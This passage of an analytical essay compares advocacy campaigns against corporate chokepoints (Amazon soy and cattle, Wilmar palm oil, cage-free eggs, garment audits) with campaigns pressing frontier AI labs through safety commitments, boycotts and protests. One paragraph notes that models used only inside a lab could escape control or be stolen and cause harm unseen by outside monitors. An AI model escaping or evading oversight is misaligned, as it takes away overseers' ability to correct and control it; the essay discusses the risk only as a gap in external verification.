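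Leakage was far greater in the cattle industry. Greenpeace used much the same method there in 2009, linking Amazon ranches through slaughterhouses to the shoe brands and supermarkets that bought their leather and beef. The largest slaughterhouse companies promised to stop buying from ranches that had recently cleared forest. Federal prosecutors in the state of Pará also sued slaughterhouses and warned their customers, and many companies signed legal settlements with similar terms.

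The slaughterhouses did change whom they bought from. Gibbs and colleagues found that in Pará, 36% of the ranches supplying JBS, the largest of the companies, had recent deforestation in 2009, but only 4% did by 2013.

Soy grows on one farm, whereas a cow may live on several ranches. One rancher breeds the calf, another fattens it and only the last sells it to the slaughterhouse. The companies checked the last ranch, so a rancher could clear forest, raise calves there and sell them to a neighbour with a clean record without the slaughterhouse detecting it. Government permits record cattle movements, but the slaughterhouses couldn't freely use them to trace their indirect suppliers.

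Many slaughterhouses also made no promise or didn't keep the one they made. Most Brazilian beef stays in Brazil, where shoppers put less pressure on companies over the Amazon than European shoppers do. So a rancher whom JBS turned away could often sell to another buyer nearby.

Researchers disagree about the net result. Alix-Garcia and Gibbs (2017) found that deforestation fell on ranches that joined the land registry early but rose on those that joined later, which cancelled the gain. Levy, Cammelli and colleagues (2023) studied a longer period and estimated that the commitments reduced cattle-driven deforestation by about 15% between 2010 and 2018, and that the reduction could have been about 50% if every slaughterhouse had made and kept them. On either estimate, the agreements lost most of their potential effect because some buyers stayed out.

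### One trader's promise on palm oil

In December 2013 Wilmar, which traded roughly 45% of the world's palm oil, promised to stop handling oil linked to deforestation, peatland drainage or worker exploitation. The promise covered all its suppliers as well as its own plantations. Campaigners had pressed Wilmar directly and through its customers and partners, including Kellogg, which had a joint venture with it in China. In June 2013, smoke from fires in Indonesia had also choked Singapore, where Wilmar has its headquarters.

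Other big traders soon adopted similar policies without needing a joint agreement, and within a few years most of the refining capacity in Indonesia and Malaysia belonged to companies with such a policy. A company at a chokepoint can apparently spread a promise to other companies, as McDonald's and Carrefour did with cage-free eggs.

Wilmar's promise was harder to carry out than the soy moratorium. The company bought most of its oil from mills it didn't own, and those mills bought fruit from other plantations, middlemen and smallholders. No public registry showed who owned each plantation. In 2018, nearly five years after the promise, Greenpeace accused 25 palm-oil groups of clearing 130,000 hectares of forest since the end of 2015, and found that Wilmar was still buying from most of them. In December of that year, after more protests, Wilmar agreed to map its suppliers' plantations and monitor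 them by satellite, which the soy traders had been doing for a decade.

Deforestation for palm oil fell in Indonesia in the second half of the 2010s, but the price of palm oil also fell, and the government restricted new plantation permits. Producers that Wilmar dropped could also sell to less demanding buyers in Asia. Wilmar's policy probably contributed to the fall in deforestation, but no estimate of its share is as careful as the one for soy.

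### How the soy moratorium ended

Brazilian law lets farmers in the Amazon clear up to a fifth of their land. The moratorium barred soy from any land cleared after July 2008, legally or not, and growers had long complained that private companies were overruling the law. State governments sided with them, and in 2024 Mato Grosso passed a law denying tax incentives to companies that join environmental agreements stricter than legal requirements. A Supreme Court justice suspended the law that December but later allowed the tax clause to take effect on 1 January 2026 (Fachin 2025, *ADI 7774 MC-REF / MT*).

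The competition authority, CADE, also challenged the moratorium. On 18 August 2025 its investigators began a cartel case against ABIOVE, ANEC and about 30 trading companies, after a complaint from the agriculture committee of Brazil's lower house. CADE ordered the working group to stop collecting and sharing data about soy sales, stop its audits and take its documents offline. Companies faced fines of up to 20% of a year's turnover. On 30 September CADE's tribunal upheld the order but postponed it to 1 January 2026, the same day as the tax clause. In November the Supreme Court suspended every case about the moratorium in the country, including this one.

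The tax clause went ahead. State auditors calculated that grain traders had received about 4.7 billion reais in tax incentives between 2019 and 2024, according to Alberta Farmer Express' *Soy trading firms to abandon Amazon protection pact in Brazil*. ADM and Bunge had received about 1.5 billion each, or 250 million a year. On 5 January 2026 Mato Grosso's governor announced that ABIOVE and major traders were leaving. Reuters' *Major Brazilian grain traders quit Amazon conservation pact* (2026) noted that about two-thirds of the companies were already gone from the moratorium's website. Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026) reported that none remained by July.

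The tax law was probably the main reason the traders left, since the cartel case was on hold at the time. The law changed both sides of Johnston's rule. Keeping the promise now had a known financial cost, while the damage from breaking it was uncertain and each trader could share the blame with the others. But the traders also had legal reasons to leave, because the cartel case could have resumed and a lawsuit in Mato Grosso was seeking more than a billion reais in damages from the pact.

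On 12 August 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the moratorium was constitutional and ended the cases against it. It also upheld the tax measures in Mato Grosso and neighbouring Rondônia. Justice Flávio Dino reasoned that companies may buy soy from whomever they like and that states may decide whom to reward (Macia 2026, *STF valida moratória da soja, mas mantém restrições com “ideia de equilíbrio”*). CADE then closed its case (MLex 2026, *Brazil’s CADE closes Soy Moratorium cartel probe after Supreme Court ruling*). But ABIOVE spoke of the moratorium in the past tense, and Mato Grosso's growers promised to fight any successor (Sá Pessoa 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws*). In late November, *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia* (Garattoni 2026) still described it as abandoned.

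Rausch and colleagues expect the end of the pact to cause about 1.4 million hectares of extra deforestation over ten years, with a margin of error of nearly half that. Two of them work for WWF-Brazil and Greenpeace Brazil, which helped run the moratorium and defended it in court. Bouças (2026) reports in *End of soy moratorium could add 1.4m hectares to Amazon deforestation* that Aprosoja points to a 37.5% fall in official deforestation alerts between August 2025 and May 2026, while the pact was collapsing. Only five of those months came after the traders left, and clearing forest and planting soy on it takes longer than that. So far the alerts are only weak evidence against the forecast, but they don't support it.

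### Five conditions for a working chokepoint

The soy, cattle and palm oil campaigns suggest five conditions that a chokepoint has to meet. These conditions come from three cases in farming, so they are a checklist rather than a tested theory.

| Condition | Amazon soy | Amazon cattle | Wilmar's palm oil |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few companies handle most of the flow | Yes, about 90% | Partly, many slaughterhouses stayed out | Partly, about 45% at first |
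| Those refused have no quick substitute | Mostly | No | Partly, other buyers in Asia |
| The companies can see breaches | Yes, field by field | Only on the last ranch | Not for the first five years |
| The companies have a reason to act | Yes, until the tax law | Yes, for those with exposed customers or prosecutors after them | Yes |
| The law lets them act | Contested from 2024 | Yes, prosecutors asked for it | Yes, it acted alone |

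A company with half the market can still be easy to replace if its competitors have spare capacity, as the ranchers found when JBS turned them away. Whether it is a chokepoint depends on how much of the refused trade the remaining companies could absorb, how soon and at what price. Campaigners should ask the same about any AI chip maker or cloud provider, however large its market share.

Whether breaches can be detected depends partly on the product and partly on what monitoring systems exist. Soy fields are visible from space, and the Brazilian government had already paid for the satellite record and the registry. Nobody had done the same for palm oil, so a map of Wilmar's suppliers might have been a better first demand, just as a supplier list can be a better first demand to make of a clothing brand.

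A chokepoint company rarely has a reason of its own to act. Cargill made money from soy whether or not the land had been deforested. It joined the refusal to buy soy from deforested land because of pressure from European retailers, and left when Mato Grosso gave it a stronger reason to leave. Most of the departing companies still have individual policies against deforestation, but Rausch and colleagues fear that the market will split, with deforestation-free soy going to strict buyers and the rest to everyone else, which would change who buys which soy without saving much forest.

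The fifth condition conflicts with the first two. A refusal works best when competitors refuse together, but competition law is meant to stop competitors from agreeing whom they will trade with. CADE's investigators argued that the traders had made such an agreement. CADE commissioner Carlos Jacques added that sharing details of suppliers and volumes can harm competition even when competitors don't discuss prices. For example, traders who know which farms the others buy from can quietly avoid bidding against each other.

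Rausch and colleagues compared the prices that farmers received inside and outside the area the moratorium covered and found no systematic difference, which is evidence against price-fixing. But CADE never ruled on the question, because the Supreme Court ordered it to close the case. Three justices had wanted CADE to decide it.

European Commission guidelines from 2023 set out when competitors may cooperate on sustainability, but American law is less forgiving. In 1978 the US Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding among engineers, and rejected the society's argument that cheap engineering endangered the public. Most of the large companies in the AI value chain are American, so a joint promise to cut off an unsafe lab could lead to an antitrust case against them even if their motives were good.

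A company can reduce the legal risk by adopting its own policy, as Wilmar did, provided that it really decides alone. A government can also reduce the risk by publishing the list. A Brazilian decree from 2023 already allows the environment ministry to name properties with no deforestation since 2008, so each trader could check the list without telling its rivals anything. But a public list would not have protected the traders from Mato Grosso's tax law, which penalises companies for making the promise.

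## Commitments that outsiders can check

The soy working group could catch a farmer breaking the rules because satellites had photographed the field. Few corporate promises come with comparable evidence. If nobody can check a promise, the campaigners who won it won't know whether it achieved anything.

The formula for a target's value leaves this out. Let *q* be the chance that the company keeps its promise, and assume that a broken promise achieves nothing:

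*V = P × q × (D + S) − R*

In the invented example, the restaurant chain was worth $0.9 million to the campaigners. If the chance that it keeps its promise, *q*, is 64%, it is worth about $0.47 million. The lab's safety framework was worth $0.2 million, and it is worth nothing once *q* drops to 71%. Outside checks raise *q* because they give a company something to lose if it breaks its promise. They also raise R, since somebody has to do the checking and follow up with companies that fall short.

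### Cage-free pledges after the 2025 deadline

A cage-free pledge is simple to judge because a company has kept it when all the eggs it uses come from hens outside cages. The Open Wing Alliance's *2022 Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Report* sorts overdue pledges into fulfilled, partly fulfilled and not reported, using a public database called ChickenWatch. According to Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, a review of the evidence for animal advocates, campaigners check what the company has published, ask a supplier to confirm it or rely on an outside audit. A pledge is therefore sometimes counted as fulfilled based only on the company's own statement.

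Compassion in World Farming, a British animal-welfare group, runs a second tracker, EggTrack, which covers the companies it considers most influential. The two trackers give very different success rates:

| Pledges counted | Date of count | Fulfilled |
|---|---|---|
| Cage-free, due by 2024 (Open Wing Alliance) | July 2025 | 92% |
| Cage-free, due by 2025 (ChickenWatch) | February 2026 | 64% |
| Cage-free, due in 2025 (EggTrack) | 2025 report | 48% |
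| Better Chicken Commitment, due by 2025 (ChickenWatch) | February 2026 | 6% |

The first figure comes from Betts (2025), *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments*, and the EggTrack figure comes from British Baker, a trade magazine.

The 64% rate overstates how well companies have kept recent pledges because it includes older ones, most of which they had already kept. If 500 pledges were due by 2024 and 1,000 in 2025, and companies kept 93% of the older ones (ChickenWatch's latest figure), they must have kept about half of the newer ones to reach 64% overall. That is close to EggTrack's result. However, 29% of the overdue pledges in EggTrack were at least three-quarters fulfilled.

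These rates also count companies, not hens. A reader pointed out to Betts that the 92% would overstate progress if the biggest egg buyers were breaking their pledges, and some of the biggest were. The hens are easier to count. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) estimated that 148.8 million American hens were cage-free on 1 July 2026, and its *Chickens and Eggs* (2026) puts the flock that lays eggs for eating at 312 million, so 48% were cage-free. In 2016 the USDA had expected the pledges to cover about 225 million hens.

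Laws also contributed to that progress, since ten states have banned battery cages or restricted the sale of eggs from them. But a study of 44 countries over 13 years, summarised by Faunalytics, found that each new pledge was associated with a rise of 0.035 percentage points in cage-free housing, even after controlling for such laws.

Companies seem to do better on the eggs that shoppers can see. Sodexo's British and Irish business had reached 99% for whole eggs but only 59% for liquid, dried and other processed eggs, according to Footprint's *Egg challenge not quite cracked*. Supply is part of the reason, since processed eggs pass through more hands. Customers also can't tell which eggs went into a muffin, though they can read an egg carton.

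The Better Chicken Commitment, which covers chickens raised for meat, has gone much worse. It has five requirements, including slower-growing breeds and outside verification, and 76% of the companies that promised to meet it by 2025 have reported no progress. Cost may not explain the whole gap. Faunalytics puts the extra cost of producing these chickens at 6 to 22%, compared with at least 8 to 19% for cage-free housing, although chicken makes up a much larger share of a fried-chicken chain's costs than eggs do of a baker's.

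### Chasing the companies that missed

Walmart was the first to back out of its cage-free egg pledge and blamed its customers and suppliers, according to *Crunch time for cage-free*, an Open Philanthropy newsletter (Bollard and Buckland, 2025). Target waited until it could blame bird flu and high egg prices. Subway still insisted that it would meet its deadline but hadn't published an update in years, while Albertsons and Marriott kept publishing updates but quietly deleted the promise to reach 100%. Of the 852 pledges in EggTrack, companies had withdrawn 50, removed the deadline from 29 and postponed 61.

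Because the pledges were about products sold in shops, outsiders could check the excuses as well. At a Target in Chicago, Bollard and Buckland found that the cheapest cage-free eggs cost $4.69 a dozen, $1.70 more than the cheapest eggs from caged hens. In Michigan, which bans the sale of caged eggs, Target sold cage-free eggs for $2.99, the same price as caged eggs in Chicago. Cage-free eggs cost only 19 cents a dozen more to produce than caged eggs. The stores were apparently charging extra because some shoppers would pay it.

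Campaigners couldn't pursue every company, so they started with Subway and Ahold Delhaize, the Dutch owner of Food Lion and Stop & Shop. Ahold Delhaize had promised in 2016 to make its own-brand eggs cage-free by 2022, and in 2019 it extended the promise to all its eggs by 2025. It missed both deadlines and gave itself until 2032. Campaigners then held hundreds of protests and released nearly a dozen undercover investigations, according to Sustainable Food Business' *Ahold Delhaize publishes cage-free timeline across US operations following activist pressure*. They also protested at its head office near Amsterdam and bought Super Bowl advertisements in New England, according to Vox.

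After a year of this, the company still kept its 2032 deadline, but the campaigners won a way to check its progress. Mercy For Animals' *Ahold Delhaize Announces Accountability Roadmap for Cage-Free Transition* lists targets for every second year from 2026, including cuts in the number of caged-egg products on the shelves. The company also agreed to report every year and to put up signs in its stores marking cage-free cartons. A shopper can therefore see by the end of 2026 whether the company is on course, instead of waiting until 2032. According to *Finally some good news*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, other companies had been watching to see whether they would have to follow.

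The next target was Kroger, which in 2022 had cut its pledge from 100% by 2025 to 70% by 2030. *Outrage Grows in Chicago and Atlanta as Kroger Faces Backlash* (Greene, 2026) reports protests in both cities, and *Kroger chose cages. Now it’s facing a global reckoning* (McInnis, 2026) describes others at its headquarters and abroad. Humane World for Animals' *Tell Kroger* compares the company unfavourably with Target and Ahold Delhaize, which had both strengthened their plans under pressure. Campaigners normally press a laggard this way, but Kroger is behind on its own promise as well as behind its rivals.

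The Humane League also went back to praising and shaming companies. Its report on food manufacturers puts Hershey and Campbell's in a "Hall of Fame", and Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods in a "Hall of Shame" for removing their policies and missing the deadline (Ohlemeier, 2026, *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust*). Companies that committed early also need monitoring. In *Tell Corporate Execs*, The Humane League accuses six global brands of abandoning their promises, including Unilever, one of the first companies to make one.

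A precise promise can also give outsiders grounds for a legal complaint, which a general promise to care about animals would not. An animal-rights group sued the grocer Aldi over its missed 2025 pledge. The group alleges that Aldi admitted in the fine print of a progress report that it would miss the date, while giving customers the impression that the plan still stood, according to Shaw Local's *Animal rights group sues Batavia-based Aldi, claims it misled consumers* (2026). Campaigners also complained about McDonald's slow progress on pig crates to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what listed companies tell investors. That brought "some good progress for pigs", according to Humane World for Animals' *Ending animal cruelty*, though the group is judging its own work.

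### Why factory audits changed little

Clothing brands had tried a more formal check by sending auditors into their suppliers' factories. Richard Locke, a political scientist then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, persuaded Nike to share its audit records for more than 800 factories in 51 countries, covering 1998 to 2005. Locke and his colleagues found that conditions at almost 80% of the suppliers had stayed the same or got worse. The scores were Nike's own, so their accuracy depended on its auditors.

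Locke's team also compared two Mexican factories that made T-shirts for Nike and had scored about the same on checklist audits lasting a day or two. One paid better and gave its workers some say over how they did their jobs, while the other relied on closer supervision and forced overtime. Audits can also fail more dangerously, as the fire at Ali Enterprises showed.

Locke thought better auditors wouldn't solve the problem, because the brands helped cause it. A buyer that changes its order at the last minute and still wants the shirts on time is in effect asking for overtime, whatever its code of conduct says. A buyer that relies on a factory also won't drop it over a bad audit score. Locke saw more improvement where the brand's staff visited often and helped managers plan production, and where government inspectors enforced the law.

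The Bangladesh Accord avoided several of these faults, partly because its inspectors answered to unions as well as brands. Fire and building safety is also easier to inspect than the treatment of workers, because inspectors can see whether a factory has a fire door, while a supervisor who bullies workers can behave well on the day of a visit.

### The promises made at Seoul

On 21 May 2024, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, the cloud providers Amazon and Microsoft, and the Chinese company Zhipu. Four more signed later, among them Nvidia. The UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) recorded additions to the list on 7 February 2025.

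The companies that signed made promises only about models they develop or deploy themselves, even though they include a chip supplier and a cloud provider. Nvidia didn't agree to refuse chips to an unsafe lab, and Amazon didn't agree to stop hosting one.

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, groups the promises under three outcomes: managing the risks, being accountable for doing so, and being open about it. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which risks would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it. If the company couldn't, it was not to develop or deploy the model.

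Tyler Johnston, who had by then set up a watchdog group called the Midas Project, graded the results. The Midas Project (2025) reported on 19 February that ten of the original sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Six got an F. The best grade was Anthropic's B−, and every company's thresholds for unacceptable risk were vague. Johnston advised readers not to take the grades too seriously, because they reflected one opinionated view of the documents. But anybody could confirm that a company hadn't published a document.

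A deadline helped, as it had with eggs. In February 2025 xAI published only a draft of its safety framework and promised a final version within three months. When the deadline passed in May without one, the Midas Project pointed this out and the press reported it. xAI published the final framework in August.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, lists twelve companies with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. So 60% of the twenty signatories had published the framework they promised, close to the 64% for cage-free pledges. The comparison makes the AI companies look better than they should, because publishing a framework is more like announcing a cage-free policy than moving hens out of cages.

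### Frameworks that became weaker

The Seoul commitments didn't stop companies from rewriting their frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list of dangers its framework tracks, and said it might relax its own safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without similar safeguards.

Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023, the company had promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The new version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and moves much of the old promise into the second group. The company would now consider a delay mainly if it believed it was leading the race and the danger was serious.

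Anthropic gave three main reasons. Tests often couldn't show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Governments had been slow to act, and the political mood had turned against regulation. And a single company couldn't meet the strictest security requirements without help. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that stopping alone would help nobody if competitors were racing ahead. Johnston's rule predicts that a lab in a race will make this argument.

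In return, Anthropic promised regular public reports on the risks of its models, outside review of some of them, and a roadmap of safety goals it would grade itself against. Ahold Delhaize did something a little similar when it weakened its main promise and added smaller ones that people can follow. But Ahold Delhaize still has to end sales of caged eggs by 2032, whereas Anthropic describes its roadmap as goals, not firm commitments. Campaigners lost the only sentence they could have used to judge when Anthropic should stop.

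### Vague pledges and the missing certifier

Johnston foresaw much of this in 2023, when he worried that companies prefer vague language. A food company will happily say it is committed to animal welfare, but it is far more reluctant to promise to follow specific cage-free guidelines, because then it can be held to them. He thought the AI companies' promises to the White House that year were closer to the vague kind. Under his rule, a vague pledge has an ask cost of about zero, so a company can use it to end a campaign while giving up very little.

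His other worry was that campaigners had no trusted body to name in a precise demand. To call for outside testing, they have to specify which tests to run, who runs them and on which models. Animal groups had faced the same problem with slower-growing chickens, because they didn't know which breeds were best. They got companies to promise to use whatever breeds a certifier called G.A.P. approved after its research with the University of Guelph, so companies could sign before anyone had settled the details.

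Nobody filled that role in AI. Johnston doubted that a lab would commit permanently to one testing group, such as METR (then part of the Alignment Research Center) or Apollo Research. Campaigners would also worry that the group's standards might slip. He wanted a body with few conflicts of interest to approve the testers' methods, so that a lab could promise to test every future model with an approved method and publish the results. Jamie Harris agreed that vague commitments were a risk to watch for but didn't think they made campaigns less promising. Johnston thought they did, because by the time people work out good safeguards it may be too late to get companies to adopt them.

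### What has partly filled the gap

Governments now do some of the certifier's work. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers of the most capable models who sign agree to write a safety framework and to send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model. They also agree to bring in independent evaluators, with some exceptions. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code is voluntary, but following it is the easiest way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act, which is mandatory.

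California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A company that significantly changes its framework has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law doesn't forbid weakening the framework, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. For a lab with billions in revenue, that penalty may matter about as little as Indonesia's $50 fine did to a factory owner, unless the bad publicity hurts more.

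The law does give watchdogs a new kind of complaint. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards applied only if a model could also work by itself for long periods, but admitted that the wording was ambiguous. Campaigners negotiating over a framework should therefore check it for ambiguous wording that a company could use to avoid a safeguard.

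Outside evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute have tested many models before release, but usually by invitation, and the lab decides how long they get and what they can see. METR had about three weeks to test OpenAI's o3. Clothing brands and their factories had the same control over auditors. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, started an institute called AVERI to develop standards for independent audits of AI companies, with several levels of assurance. AVERI is the closest thing yet to what Johnston wanted, but no lab has to accept its standards.

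How much an outsider can verify depends on the promise:

| A lab's promise | Who can check it |
|---|---|
| To publish a safety framework | Anyone |
| Not to weaken it | Anyone who keeps the old version |
| To test a model before releasing it | The EU's AI Office, and evaluators whom the lab lets in |
| To hold back a model that is too dangerous | Mostly the lab, which runs the tests and interprets them |
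| To protect models used only inside the company | The lab, with summaries going to the state of California |
| To stop training stronger models | Nobody reliably, until the lab releases one |

The largest gap in what outsiders can check is models used only inside a lab. A lab can use its newest model for its own coding and research for months before customers see it, and a model that escapes control or is stolen could do harm without ever going on sale. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, but the public can't read them. Satellite images can show a data centre but not what its chips are training.

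Animal campaigners sent investigators into barns with hidden cameras to see what companies kept private. Nobody can inspect a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, that way, so outsiders depend on staff who are willing to talk. SB 53 protects some of them from retaliation. Campaigners who want promises about internal models could also ask a lab to extend that protection to all its employees and contractors. This would cost the company little, and campaigners could check it by reading a contract, which they can't do with the promises themselves.

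## Frontier labs as targets

Campaigners can press a frontier lab directly instead of going through its suppliers or customers. By December 2026 they had tried a boycott, marches, hunger strikes, blockades and a lawsuit. Only the boycott was soon followed by a concession, when OpenAI agreed to new wording in one contract.

### QuitGPT and the Pentagon contract

QuitGPT, a campaign urging people to stop using ChatGPT, began in January 2026 with complaints about politics. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife had given $25 million to a group that supports President Trump, and the US immigration agency ICE was using an OpenAI model to screen job applicants. A month later, OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon made the campaign widely known.

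The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude without restrictions, but Anthropic insisted on ruling out its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that can decide to strike without human oversight. The talks collapsed on 27 February, and the Trump administration said it would label the company a "supply-chain risk". Within hours Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that OpenAI had made its own deal with the Pentagon. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the deal let the military use OpenAI's models on classified networks "for all lawful purposes". Altman had publicly backed Anthropic's position earlier that week.

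QuitGPT accused OpenAI of accepting killer robots and mass surveillance for the sake of profit. It told users to switch to privacy-focused chatbots such as Confer and Lumo, or to Claude or Gemini, and strongly advised against Grok.

The organisers soon said that 1.5 million people had taken action. Farrant explains in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* that this figure covers anyone who cancelled a subscription, shared a boycott message on social media or signed up on the website. A few days later the organisers claimed 2.5 million signatures. Neither number measures how many customers OpenAI lost.

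Data from Sensor Tower, an app-tracking firm with no stake in the boycott, showed Americans uninstalling the ChatGPT app at a rate 295% above normal, according to TechRadar's *'It just looked opportunistic and sloppy'* (2026). Downloads fell by 13%, and one-star reviews rose by 775% in a single day. But percentage rises are hard to interpret without the starting numbers, and someone can delete the app and keep using the website. Some users were also angry for other reasons, since OpenAI had recently retired GPT-4o, an older model, and many complained that ChatGPT's answers were getting worse.

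Alberto (2026), in *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?*, tries to estimate what the boycott cost OpenAI. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, and OpenAI was aiming for roughly $30 billion of revenue in 2026. He supposes that 10 million people left and that one in twenty of them had been paying $20 a month. OpenAI would then lose $120 million a year, or 0.4% of its target. Even if all 2.5 million signatories had cancelled a $20 subscription, which they surely hadn't, the loss would have been $600 million, or 2%. By comparison, Soule reports a 4.7% fall in sales for the clothing companies in the anti-sweatshop campaigns.

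The boycott's effect is also hard to find in longer-run data, because ChatGPT was already losing market share. By Alberto's figures, its share of the US market for chatbot apps fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026, or about two percentage points a month. Another six-point drop by the end of April would only have continued that trend. Whatever damage the boycott did in March, OpenAI had more demand than it could serve by September. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers for its $200-a-month plan that month because use of its new model, Astra, was straining its computing capacity.

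### Why OpenAI changed the contract

OpenAI began renegotiating within four days. In a public question-and-answer session on the Saturday after the deal, critics asked Katrina Mulligan, its head of national security partnerships, what would happen if the military bought data such as phone location records and had an OpenAI model analyse it. "We can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets", she replied. By Tuesday the company was promising contract terms that restricted the use of such data.

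*Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) describes the other changes, which also concerned surveillance. The new wording bars the military from deliberately using OpenAI's systems to spy on Americans in the United States. The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, including the National Security Agency, would need a separate contract change before they could use the systems. The revision doesn't address autonomous weapons, the other half of QuitGPT's complaint. Legal experts questioned how enforceable the restrictions were, and outsiders can't read the whole contract because it covers a classified system.

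Lost subscriptions are unlikely to explain such a quick change, since OpenAI couldn't have known by then how many people had left for good. But its managers could see that weekend that Claude had passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free app in Apple's App Store, that critics had covered the pavement outside OpenAI's offices in chalk, and that the press was reporting all of it. King's research on boycotts likewise found that news coverage influenced companies more than lost sales did.

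The company's own staff also objected. Many had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's refusal before OpenAI announced its deal. Leo Gao, who works on keeping OpenAI's models under control, called the contract's safeguards "window dressing". Aidan McLaughlin, another researcher, wrote that he didn't think the deal was worth it, and nearly 500,000 people saw the post. Kahn thought the executives' public defence that weekend was partly aimed at employees.

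Staff pressure probably mattered more than the boycott, but nobody can prove it, because everything happened over the same few days at a single company. There is no comparison group like the one Harrison and Scorse had in Indonesia. The demand was also easy for OpenAI to meet, provided the Pentagon agreed. OpenAI said it already shared Anthropic's two red lines, so it only had to put one of them more firmly into writing.

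The boycott would have been much weaker without a rival to switch to. Rutger Bregman, a historian who was among the first to promote it, argued that successful boycotts have a clear target and good alternatives. Claude was a good alternative, and Anthropic had just refused the contract that people were angry about. American installs of Claude rose 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday. Alberto reports that Claude's paying subscribers more than doubled in the first weeks of 2026, though some of that growth came before the dispute.

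Whether this was a good result depends on what the campaigners wanted. People who worried about surveillance saw customers reward the company that had refused, which might encourage other labs to do the same. But the government was punishing that company at the same time, and its $200 million Pentagon contract was at stake. For people who want every lab to stop, switching from ChatGPT to Claude only moves money from one frontier lab to another.

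### Staff as a lever

Employees have changed labs' behaviour before. Pi and colleagues describe how Google's staff got the company to stop working on Project Maven. In May 2024, journalists revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it or risk losing their shares in the company. Within about a week, OpenAI released most of them from the agreements.

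In November 2023 OpenAI's staff showed how much power they have and that they can use it against people trying to restrain the company. After the board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and the company took him back within five days. Several board members lost their seats, including Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy.

A lab racing its rivals gives in when a campaign would slow it down more than meeting the campaign's demand would. Resignations are the clearest way to slow a lab down, because it can't quickly replace its best researchers and some of them will go to a rival. Cancelled subscriptions don't have this effect, so a campaign that persuades 20 researchers could put more pressure on a lab than one that persuades a million users.

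But employees care about some demands much more than others. Many will sign a letter against surveillance, but fewer will back a halt to training, since that would end the work they joined to do. A halt would also lower the value of the shares many of them own, which become easier to sell once the company goes public.

### Marches, blockades and hunger strikes

Campaigns for a halt ask for far more than a contract clause. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices in San Francisco, and Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began one outside Google DeepMind's in London. Trazzi wanted Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, to say that the company would stop releasing stronger models if the other labs did too. Trazzi stopped after about a week for medical reasons, Sheremet after 16 days and Reichstadter after about 30. Neither company agreed to any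 of their demands.

In January 2026 an interviewer at Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in, and he said he thought so. That is close to the statement Trazzi had wanted, but there is no evidence that the strike influenced Hassabis. He was answering a hypothetical question and had long called for international cooperation.

Larger protests followed. *Hundreds protest at Open AI, Anthropic offices in San Francisco* (Hunter, 2026) reports that on 11 July hundreds of people marched from OpenAI's headquarters to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind behind a banner reading "Stop the AI race". On 20 October a new group called Irreplaceable held rallies across 50 American cities and campuses. Only about two dozen people came to the one outside OpenAI's office, according to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026). Climate activists, civil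 rights leaders and national labour unions founded Irreplaceable, which mainly wants Congress to pass laws. The rally outside OpenAI was partly meant to lobby lawmakers, so it makes little sense to judge it by whether OpenAI gave in.

Some protesters have gone further. In February 2025 police arrested members of a group called Stop AI who had blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. Police also made arrests outside Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day its shares began trading (Katsuyama 2026, *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*). The timing was clever, because investors and journalists were already watching the company, but the protest didn't produce a concession. Most people in AI safety seem unwilling to take part in anything so drastic. In *From hunger strikes to human barricades*, Pho (2026) finds this odd in a movement that fears the end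 of the world.

Elliot Callender, 22, began a hunger strike outside the same building a few days later. He wanted Anthropic to stop recursive self-improvement (using AI to build better AI). According to Davis's *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (2026), he also wanted it to stop training models and to spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty.

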